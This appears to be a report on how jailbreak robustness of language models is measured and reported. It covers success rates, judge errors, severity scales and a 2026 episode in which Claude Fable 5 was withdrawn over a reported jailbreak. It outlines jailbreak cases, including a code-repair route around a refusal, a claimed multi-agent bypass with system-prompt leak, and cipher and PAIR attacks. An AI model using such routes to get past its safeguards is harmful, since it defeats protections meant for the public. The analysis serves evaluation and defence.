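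The filters probably explain more. OpenAI gives the 59% while describing improvements to the model's own refusals, which it treats as a separate layer from its filters. It also says there that it had greatly strengthened the filters around GPT-5.6 by adding classifiers for cybersecurity misuse and covering more of the universal jailbreaks its automated testing had found. Such filters should be good at catching attacks like FAR.AI's static combinations of known techniques, and a filter did stop some of the attacks in *For Research Purpose Only*.

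The attacks also differed. Developers often build test sets from jailbreaks that worked on earlier models. If OpenAI did so here, its set would be harder than a random sample. The scores of 0.954 and 0.945 are for another subject, in which companies have invested heavily.

If this explanation is right, FAR.AI's result is more relevant to the risk from members of the public using GPT-5.6 Sol with its normal safeguards, while the 59% is a better guide to what would happen if an attacker got past the filters.

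Claude Fable 5 has a similar pair of results. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, while the tree search in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* broke 5.02% of individual requests. Both can be true because an attack can succeed on one request in 20 without coming near 75%. The filters may also have differed, since Anthropic added a classifier when it brought the model back on 1 July. FAR.AI ran its tests after that change, whereas AI4I had announced its first results in June. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the classifier blocks one known technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure the model's resistance to jailbreaks in general.

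### What a risk assessor can take from each number

| Measure | What it tells a risk assessor | What makes it go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate for a stated number of tries | How often a given attack gets a harmful answer | A new model, filter or configuration, or test items that leak into training data |
| Money | How cheaply someone with a given set of tools can find a reusable jailbreak | Falling prices, better tools, or publication of a jailbreak |
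| Expert hours | How long safeguards hold up against a skilled team | More experienced attackers, or publication of a jailbreak |
| None found | How rare successful attacks are among those the testers tried | A single success, or attacks outside the tested group |

A success rate and the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer to 3% of jailbroken requests, scattered across subjects, but has no universal jailbreak. A second model refuses everything in a standard test, but an expert can find a method in a day that gets it to answer any harmful request. The first model looks worse by success rate, and the second looks worse by expert hours. The first may be the bigger problem when one answer is enough, as with a threatening letter. The second would be more useful for a weapons project that needs hundreds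 of reliable answers.

Dollar estimates of the cost of finding a jailbreak depend partly on the price of using the model. Anthropic charges less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1. If test prompts cost less to run as a result, the estimate falls even if the safeguards are equally strong. Likewise, an expensive model will look more secure than a cheap one that resists the same attacks. Reporting the number of candidates tried alongside the price would let readers separate the effect of price from the strength of the safeguards.

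Money and hours both measure what it takes to be the first to find a jailbreak. FAR.AI notes that its prices measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what anyone would pay for one. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can copy it with almost no money or time until the developer blocks it. The institute, for example, succeeded in 10 minutes with a public attack. An assessor worried about amateurs therefore also needs to know how quickly the developer learns of published jailbreaks and blocks them.

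New releases can make all four measures out of date within weeks. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July 2026 and published the results on 29 July. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is dated 3 September. By then, the finding that neither company's flagship had a universal jailbreak was seven weeks old, and both companies had improved on the tested models, at least in capability. Davies's figures are now a year old. They are still good evidence that protection varies widely between subjects and companies, but they are not a reliable basis for estimating how many hours it would take to jailbreak a model from late 2026.

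## The 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public, while the less restricted Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government restricted both models over a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic took them offline for everyone. Nobody appears to have published a success rate for that jailbreak, and the argument over it was mostly about things a success rate doesn't measure.

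### From launch to return

According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, US officials heard within days of Fable 5's launch that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable the model, so the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive. It was the first time the government had used such powers to restrict an AI model.

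Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, said that the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm and received an error message recommending Opus 4.8.

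On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the government had lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July after almost three weeks offline.

### Amazon's report and Pliny's claim

Two claims about jailbreaking Fable 5 became public in June, and only Amazon's is known to have prompted the directive.

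The best public description of Amazon's work comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report. In the passages Willison quotes, she says the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems but complied when asked to repair it. The researchers then used a series of manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

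The second claim came from Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Pliny claimed to have got past the safeguards on sensitive cybersecurity and chemistry topics by prompting with several AI agents, and to have leaked the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Anthropic replied that the posted examples didn't show a real bypass of its core safeguards. The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. The leak matters less, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't try to stop people from extracting them.

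### The government's concern

The government said little in public. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. CNAS quotes the administration as describing a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner".

Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, and its safeguards kept those abilities from the general public. It is therefore reasonable to worry that a gap in those safeguards could be more dangerous than the same gap in a weaker model's.

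There was also some reason to doubt that a limited jailbreak would stay limited. CNAS cites Anthropic's model card for Fable 5, which reported that the UK AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. CNAS doesn't call this jailbreak universal, and Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal one. Timm and colleagues didn't find one in July either, though they tried only static jailbreaks.

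### Anthropic's defence

On 12 June, Anthropic described the finding as a potential narrow jailbreak that had exposed a small number of minor, previously known flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. Over the next two weeks it tested this claim, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration.

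This is good evidence that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't have got elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what the method could have produced on harder code. A task that even Haiku 4.5 can complete can't show whether a jailbreak has unlocked abilities far beyond Haiku's, for the same reason that success rates near 100% can't show which attack is stronger. A better test would be to try the method on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find and check whether Fable 5 finds them too. Anthropic said that the reported technique hadn't exposed any ability unique to Mythos, but it didn't describe a test of this kind.

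The exploit demonstration is also somewhat at odds with Anthropic's description of the episode as routine defensive work. In its list of what Fable 5's filters should stop, Anthropic rates finding flaws that other tools can already find as low-risk but developing exploits as high-risk. The code could be both an exploit and routine defensive work if it was written to test a repair, as Moussouris's account suggests, because such a test often has to trigger the flaw to show that the repair works. But the same code could help an attacker whose target hasn't installed the repair.

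Anthropic's broader objection was to the standard the government seemed to be applying. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model. CNAS's history of jailbreaks gives this argument some support. In April 2026, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, and no export control followed. A defender of the directive could answer that GPT-5.5 had less dangerous abilities to unlock. That may be right, but then the directive has to be justified by what the jailbreak made available, not merely by its existence.

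Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof implies that some prompt will always get through, so "no jailbreaks" is an impossible condition for release. It doesn't show how hard that prompt would be to find, or whether the model's answer would be of any use.

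### Outside experts and other interests

Moussouris thought Fable 5 had worked as intended. Software defenders need to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and Moussouris argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. Willison agreed and called the reasoning behind the ban absurd, because security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix.

Their objection is strong when applied to the reported outputs. It is less convincing as a general defence of the method, because an ordinary request to repair code can still reveal a serious, unknown flaw. Whether that matters depends on how good the model is at finding such flaws, and Fable 5 has filters because its underlying model is unusually good at it.

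Nearly everyone involved had a reason to favor one interpretation. Anthropic was losing access to customers for its best public model, and it ran the retests and wrote the fullest account of them. It also chose to show Moussouris the report, though she says she wasn't paid. Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service but also makes competing models. Officials who had just used an unprecedented power had a reason to present the threat as serious. There may also have been personal friction. In an Axios report that Willison quotes, an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might be enough to resolve the matter.

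### Why a success rate wouldn't have helped

Suppose Amazon's researchers had tried their method on 100 pieces of code and it had worked on 95. The government could have said that the safeguards failed 95% of the time, while Moussouris could have said that the model correctly fixed bugs 95% of the time. They would have agreed about what the model did in each case but not about what counts as a success, so repeating the test on 10,000 pieces of code wouldn't have resolved their disagreement.

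Anthropic's filters make the choice of criterion especially important because they deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this zone a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by how far they get:

| Jailbreak | What it unlocks |
|---|---|
| Minor | Requests inside the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones |
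| Narrow harmful | One specific harmful behaviour |
| Universal | A whole class of harmful behaviours |

A tester who counts every bypassed refusal would score all three as successes. A more cautious model would look worse on this count, because a wider margin makes it refuse more harmless requests, which gives people more refusals to bypass. Anthropic placed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in the minor group. That judgement depends on where Anthropic drew the line around the core harmful behaviours, so outsiders can accept it only if they also accept that line.

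A success rate also doesn't measure what happens after a jailbreak works. Anthropic kept data from Fable 5 customers for 30 days to investigate and stop attacks. A jailbreak that works every time is less useful to an attacker if it gets them banned after an hour.

### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software security already has a common scale for the severity of flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In its 30 June announcement, Anthropic proposed a similar system for jailbreaks and said it was working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A fuller draft followed within days, and *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) covered it on 4 July.

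The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, has five levels. It starts at CJS-0, for findings that are only informational, and rises through low, medium and high to CJS-4, for critical ones. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The level comes from scores on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | Work at the level of a domain expert, or a large speed-up for experts |
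| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

Capability gain is how much hacking knowledge the model supplies, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the user needs. A jailbreak that only an expert prompter could use might still produce work that would impress a professional hacker.

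The scorer first rates the jailbreak's capability gain. If that is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or widely known the method is. Otherwise, the scorer adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, which can be raised but not lowered. It can be raised for a single very serious output, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the method is narrow or unreliable. It can also be raised if there is no quick fix or if the jailbreak could be combined with other known ones.

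On this scale, a method with a low success rate can still be severe. Suppose one method always gets a model to repair flaws that every scanner already detects. Its success rate is 100%, and its severity is CJS-0. Suppose another method works once in 200 tries, a rate of 0.5%, but finds an unknown critical flaw when it does. Its unreliability lowers its score for ease of weaponization, and also its score for capability gain if an expert has to sort good results from bad. It would still be far more serious than the first method, and the scorer could raise its level further because of the flaw it found.

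If we accept Anthropic's retests, Amazon's finding would score at or near zero for capability gain, and at exactly zero it would be classed as only informational. This result is not fully independent, because Anthropic drafted the scale within weeks of the directive, and the scale's first step is the same comparison with other models that Anthropic had based its defence on. The comparison is still sensible, but someone other than Anthropic should check the scores.

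### How Log4Shell changes from severe to harmless

Log4Shell was a flaw in widely used logging software, and its disclosure in December 2021 set off urgent repairs around the world. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find the flaw at two different times. In December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would be severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak adds no capability and rates CJS-0. The model gives the same answer in both cases, and its success rate could be identical.

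Success rates usually go out of date because the target or the attacks change. A severity rating can go out of date even if both stay the same, because other tools gain the same capabilities. Scores on different axes can also move in opposite directions. When only a few companies and officials knew about Amazon's method, it was presumably hard for outsiders to obtain. Within four days of the directive, press reports and blog posts had described the general idea, which would have raised the method's discoverability score.

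A scale that measures a jailbreak against whatever else is available can miss a growing danger. If several companies release models that can all find a dangerous type of flaw, a jailbreak of any one of them will score low, even though attackers can now do more than before. The scale helps a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, but a government worried about the total danger from AI would also need to track how quickly the available alternatives are improving.

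### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system, similar to CVSS, that grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria correspond closely to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It therefore includes Anthropic's main American rival, which Anthropic hadn't named among its partners on the summer draft.

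Resilient Cyber, a cybersecurity newsletter, had already set out the main objections to such scales in its response to Anthropic's proposal. CVSS gave everyone a common vocabulary, but organisations then used its scores to decide which flaws to repair first, and the scores worked poorly for that purpose. A severity score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected system. The newsletter cites research that found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based repair rules with a decision method that considers more of the circumstances.

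Jailbreak scores could repeat this mistake, because the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that can act on a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Measures of capability gain and ease of use don't fully capture that difference. A developer could reasonably argue that it needs one score for the model it sells and that customers should adjust it for their own systems, but Resilient Cyber says most organisations never made such adjustments with CVSS.

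The other objection is that companies would be grading failures of their own products. Gleave and co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, decide alone when to fix them and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies. A public scale would at least give outside researchers a basis for challenging a low rating, but no say in the final one. Moving the scale from one company to an association of developers doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

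Resilient Cyber would prefer a home such as OWASP, a software-security organisation with its own scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. CNAS wants two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency, to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models from across the industry. They would then judge it on four criteria of their own: how many kinds of request it works on, how dangerous the answers are, how many people could obtain it, and whether it works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks.

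The last of these is a useful addition because a method that fails after one answer is of little help in a long cyberattack. Independent retests would also have helped in June, when the public had only Anthropic's word that weaker models could match Fable 5's results. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive, so it wouldn't have been disinterested either.

### What "over 99%" covers

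Anthropic considered Amazon's finding minor, but it trained a new filter against the technique before Fable 5 returned. Anthropic says the filter blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small share of cases the model may still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The figure applies to one technique. It doesn't cover other ways of getting Fable 5 to look for flaws, or other subjects such as biology. Anthropic didn't say how many cases it tested or how much they varied, so readers can't tell how well the filter works against someone who keeps changing their approach.

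Shen's team found that rewording got some blocked prompts working again on GPT-3.5 in 2023, and it might do the same here. Retries could also matter, because even a 1% chance of getting past the filter grows over many attempts, unless the filter always returns the same result for the same text.

How much help a block withholds from the user is also unclear. When the filter stops a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws and produced the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests. Opus 4.8 may therefore supply much of what Fable 5 withheld. This fits Anthropic's view that the flaws were harmless to reveal, but the 99% then measures how well the filter recognises a technique, not how much it reduces the help an attacker gets.

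Resilient Cyber states that CAISI independently verified the figure, but Anthropic didn't claim this. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is a general endorsement, reported by the company under review, and it doesn't confirm the figure.

The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Some increase was hard to avoid because the technique relied on asking the model to repair code, a routine request from programmers. Anthropic lists debugging and fixing simple flaws among the benign uses that its filters aren't meant to stop. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, users had complained before the suspension that the model was too restrictive.

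Anthropic didn't say how many more harmless requests the new filter would block. At launch, Bansal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* put the rate at which Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model at under 5%. That figure combines justified and mistaken blocks on several subjects, and it predates the new filter.

A hypothetical example shows why even a small increase in blocked harmless requests could matter. Suppose that 100 of every million coding requests use the technique, and that the new filter blocks 99 of them along with an extra 0.5% of the harmless requests. It would block about 5,000 harmless requests, or roughly 50 for every attack it stopped. If the technique gives attackers nothing new, the filter would add almost no safety in exchange for those 5,000 interruptions. They would be easier to justify if the technique could also draw out flaws that only Mythos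 5 can find.

Anthropic said in June that it would keep refining the filter to reduce these mistakes, and by September it had promised that Fable 5.1 would intervene less often on cybersecurity. The 99% figure applies to the filter released with Fable 5's return on 1 July, and a looser filter might block the technique less reliably.

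## What a published attack success rate should state

Research papers often leave out as much information as Anthropic did when it reported its figure of over 99%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define the attack success rate ambiguously and omit its calculation from their published code. Readers can rarely correct such a figure later, because they would need a detailed record of individual responses. Chouldechova's team had to run new experiments on decoding settings because the existing logs weren't detailed enough.

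### What testers are asked to report

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations. Testers should define what they are measuring, including the success criterion, the requests of interest and the attacker's resources. They should compare only quantities that match and are relevant to their claim. They should check that an answer to each test request would meet the success criterion. They should also publish the judge's error rates for each target and attack, and correct for any large differences in those rates.

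The first two require little beyond careful thought. The third takes an expert about 17 hours for 500 requests, at two minutes each. The fourth takes by far the most work, because every pairing of target and attack needs its own human labels.

A proposal from May 2026 concerns the settings of the attack itself, such as its template or its number of rounds. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, object that papers usually headline the best setting. (Carsten Maple also led the MLCommons benchmark.) They want testers to publish the rate for every setting they tried, along with two summary figures:

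variant sensitivity = (best rate − average rate) / best rate

union coverage = share of requests that at least one setting broke

The test used 100 HarmBench requests with PAIR and with a cipher attack, which teaches the model a code and then sends the request in that code.

| Attack and target | Settings | Best | Average | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
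| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Cipher, Mistral 7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Cipher, Qwen3 0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Cipher, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The last row best supports the proposal. Someone who read only that the best setting succeeded 17% of the time wouldn't guess that 43% of the requests were vulnerable to at least one setting.

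Union coverage over 36 settings counts a request as broken if any of 36 attempts succeeds. Some of the gain probably comes from retrying rather than from using different settings, but the team didn't check how many requests would have broken if they had run the best setting 36 times.

Variant sensitivity depends on which settings the tester includes. On Mistral 7B, the cipher attack did far better at one level of encoding than at any other. The six settings at that level had an average success rate of about 66%, so a tester who ran only those would report a sensitivity of 0.19 instead of 0.80. By the paper's definition, that level leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the request isn't encoded at all. A plain-request baseline would have shown whether the attack worked better than asking directly.

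The extra work is small for anyone who has already run several settings to find the best one. But a tester who picks the best of 36 settings on the same requests used for the headline rate will tend to overstate that rate, because which setting scores highest depends partly on luck. Choosing the setting on a separate set of requests avoids this.

The third contribution is a survey in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, for which Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) looked for statistical methods in 40 papers on the safety of language models. They report in the main text that four papers (10%) used any, but explain in the appendix that two of those used statistics for another purpose. The remaining two (5%) report precision and recall, which don't show whether a difference between success rates could be due to chance. With so small a count, the share in the wider literature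 could be anywhere from about 1% to 17% if the 40 were a random sample, but tests for chance differences would still be uncommon.

The team's experiments show why a report should include details of the set-up. One encoding attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B 1.5% of the time with a system prompt that told the model to be cautious and harmless, and 6.5% of the time without it. The success rate against one version of the open model Zephyr fell from 96% to zero when the team removed a sentence telling the model how to begin its answer. Three tables list rates of 22.1%, 23.1% and 24.2% for Llama 2 in what appears to be the same configuration, which gives a rough idea of how much results can vary between runs.

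A significance test takes almost no computing once the responses exist, but repeated runs can take a lot. Machado and colleagues estimate that their experiments took 4,605 hours of computing. Searching for adversarial strings took 2,664 hours, best-of-N took 1,831, and all the other attack runs and judging took 110. Running everything five times would take about 23,000 hours, but leaving out the string search and best-of-N would reduce that to 550.

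All three groups want testers to list what they ran and to stop treating one number from one configuration as a property of the attack or the model. Nguyen and colleagues add that, unless testers report the variation across complete repeated runs, readers should treat a difference in success rates as a description of that test, not as an established result.

The proposals are less compatible on the use of averages. Chouldechova and colleagues would ask which attacker the average over 36 settings describes, and there is no obvious answer, because no attacker picks settings at random from a researcher's grid. The best rate and the union coverage, each reported with its number of tries, seem more useful than the average.

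### From 40 flagged responses to a published entry

Suppose a tester sends 500 attacked requests to a model, collects one response to each, and a judge flags 40 of them, or 8%. Checks against 200 harmful and 200 harmless responses that people have labelled give the judge a true-positive rate (TPR) of 0.90 and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.05. The correction for judge errors gives

(0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.035

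or 3.5%. About 24 of the 40 flags are probably false alarms.

The interval around this figure has to allow for the limited number of requests and for the limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues combine them as follows, where p is the observed rate, r the corrected rate, n the number of requests, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of harmless and harmful labels:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + r² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

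The interval is roughly the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. With Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples, it runs from 0% to 7.8%. A tester who treated the judge's error rates as exact would get 0.7% to 6.3% and wrongly conclude that the attack must sometimes work.

In this example, about 60% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate and nearly all the rest from the sample of requests. This determines which extra work would help:

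| Version of the test | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| As described | 0% to 7.8% |
| 5,000 requests, with the judge still flagging 8% | 0% to 6.6% |
| 1,000 harmless labels instead of 200 | 0.5% to 7.1% |
| 20 harmful labels instead of 200 | 0% to 8.3% |
| No judge: people read 400 of the responses and find 14 harmful | 2.1% to 5.8% |

Testing ten times as many requests barely narrows the interval, because the judge's error rate is still uncertain. The last row uses the same 400 human labels as the first and gives a much narrower interval. For a test this small with so few successes, people should read the responses themselves. An automated judge is more useful when there are many tries per request or many models.

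In the example, only about 18 of the 500 responses are actually harmful, so most of the 200 harmful examples used to check the judge would have to come from other attacks or models. According to *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a study of automated scoring in conversations with language models, adding labels narrows the interval but doesn't show that the labelled responses resemble those in the test. In that study, 48 labelled responses per group were too few for a precise corrected figure. But the number of harmful examples matters little when the success rate is low, and 20 would do almost as well as 200.

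A publishable entry for the invented test might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Chance that one try with attack A gets a harmful answer to a request about fraud or cybercrime |
| Target | Model X, snapshot of 3 November 2026, through the developer interface; temperature 1.0, no system prompt |
| Safeguards in force | Trained refusals and default filters; 12 blocked requests counted as failures |
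| Attack | Code version 1.4; best of six settings, chosen on 50 other requests |
| Requests | List version 2; two experts confirmed that answering each one would break the policy |
| Success criterion | Specific, usable help with the request |
| Judge | Version 2.1; TPR 0.90, FPR 0.05; 200 harmful labels, mostly from other attacks, and 200 harmless ones |
| Raw result | 40 of 500 flagged, one try each (8.0%) |
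| Corrected result | 3.5%, 95% interval 0% to 7.8% |
| Same requests without the attack | 28 of 500 flagged (5.6%), corrected to 0.7% |
| Test dates | 10 to 12 November 2026 |

The entry should include the result for plain requests because an attack can make a model more cautious. In the MLCommons test, Maple and colleagues found that three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests, perhaps because those models recognised the jailbreaks. The entry should also list any exclusions. Maple and colleagues ran twelve attacks but left one out of the analysis because the team's evaluator couldn't handle the responses.

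### Zero successes in 300 trials

An entry with no successes also needs an upper limit, like the one behind FAR.AI's $14,000 figure. If the true success rate is r and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − r)^300. Setting this to 5% gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

or about 1%. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 100 tries would still produce a perfect score in about one test out of 20. "No successful attacks in 300 trials" therefore supports a claim that the rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence, and nothing stronger.

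This limit is too low if the judge misses successes. It rises to 1.1% if the judge catches 90% of them (a TPR of 0.90), and to almost 6% if the judge catches 17.4%, the rate Gao measured for one small judge.

The limit is also too low if the trials aren't independent. For example, the 300 trials might be ten tries at each of 30 requests. If the model either always answers a given request or never does, the extra tries add no information, and failure on all 30 requests is consistent with a true success rate of almost 10%. The entry should therefore give both the number of requests and the number of tries per request. The limit applies only to the attack the tester ran.

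### Versions, dates and re-tests

A paper that reports an attack success rate should identify the model snapshot, the safeguards in force, the attack code, the judge version, the request list and the test date, so that someone can repeat the test or notice that it is out of date. Changing any of the first five can alter the result, though some changes take much less work than others.

| Change | What to run again |
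|---|---|
| New snapshot, or more training | The whole test, on the old and new snapshots |
| New or looser filter, or a different fallback model | The whole test, plus harmless requests |
| New system prompt, tools or default settings | The whole test in the new configuration |
| New attack code or attacker model | The attack, on any older model in the comparison as well |
| New judge or new judge instructions | Only the judging, on saved responses, with fresh checks against human labels |
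| New request list | Every model in the comparison |
| Newly published jailbreak | That jailbreak, without waiting for the next full test |

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, has similar triggers for risk assessments in general. Its imaginary developer runs light tests whenever effective computing power doubles, after each stage of later training, and before giving the model new tools. Loosening a filter wouldn't set off the first trigger, because it requires no extra training of the model. But the developer also repeats the full assessment after material changes to the model's configuration, which should cover filters.

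A trend in attack success rates is meaningful only if the old and new models were given the same test. Suppose a judge flagged 12% of the old model's responses last year, and a newer judge flags 8% of the new model's responses this year. If both judges have a true positive rate of 90%, but the old one's false positive rate was 9% and the new one's is 5%, the corrected success rates are 3.7% and 3.5%, so almost all of the apparent improvement came from replacing the judge.

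Running both models in the same week with the same attack, requests and judge removes this problem. If the judge makes each kind of error equally often on both models, the false alarms also cancel:

difference in true rates = difference in observed rates / (TPR − FPR)

With 60 flags for the old model and 40 for the new one, the estimated improvement is 0.04 / 0.85, or 4.7 percentage points. If the error rates differ between the models, the tester has to correct each result separately, as *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* does with the groups it compares. The paper also counts how many labels would have to change for a difference to vanish. One difference would vanish if seven of 600 labels changed, and another only if 50 did. This count is easy to publish, and readers without statistical training can understand it.

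Once a company withdraws the old snapshot, nobody can run the new attack on it. Testers who kept its responses can still score them with the new judge, but they should say that the trend covers only the old attack.

### Using the entry in a risk assessment

An attack success rate is an average over requests that the tester chose, but attackers send the requests they care about. These might be much easier or harder to get answered, as Franco's results for psychological manipulation suggest. If a model receives 100,000 jailbreak attempts a month, the number of harmful answers could therefore be far from the 3,500 implied by a published rate of 3.5%.

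Attackers also retry and share what works, so the number of harmful answers may depend mainly on how far a successful prompt spreads before the developer blocks it. But a provider may ban an attacker after a few attempts, and many harmful answers never lead to harm.

Even a crude model shows how much detection matters. Suppose someone keeps trying until an attempt succeeds or a failed attempt gets them banned. If each try succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to a ban with probability c, then

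chance of success before a ban = p / (p + (1 − p) × c)

With p at 3.5% and c at 1%, this is 78%. Halving the success rate lowers it to 64%, while raising the chance of a ban to 10% instead lowers it to 27%. A developer could greatly reduce the risk without changing the attack success rate. The benefit would be smaller if banned users can easily open new accounts, and the calculation also leaves out changes of tactics.

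An assessor should start with a particular attacker and goal, then look for an entry with matching requests, tries and safeguards. The upper end of the interval is the safer figure for judging whether the safeguards are strong enough. In the invented entry, it is 7.8%, more than twice the headline rate. The assessor should also write down in advance which result would overturn the conclusion, such as an upper limit above 10% in the next test.

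### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, contains similar ideas. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, applies to developers of the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

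Companies that sign the chapter promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and jailbreaking is one example it gives of such pressure. They must assess how well the safeguards work, how people have got around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The tests must be reproducible and valid both within the test setting and outside it. The chapter lists ways to show this, including large enough samples, measures of statistical significance, repeated runs under different conditions, and keeping test data out of training.

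Before releasing a model, a company sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report that describes the versions on sale, how the company ran and scored its tests, and why it considers the risks acceptable. The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the conditions under which the company's reasoning would no longer hold. When deciding whether the risks are acceptable, the company must leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that someone gets around the safeguards.

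The company must update the report when it has reason to believe that the report's justification has been seriously undermined, for instance by a serious incident or a material change in the model's capabilities. If the company causes the change, it must finish the update before releasing the changed version. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it qualifies as similarly safe to an approved model. Each update needs a version number, a date and a list of changes.

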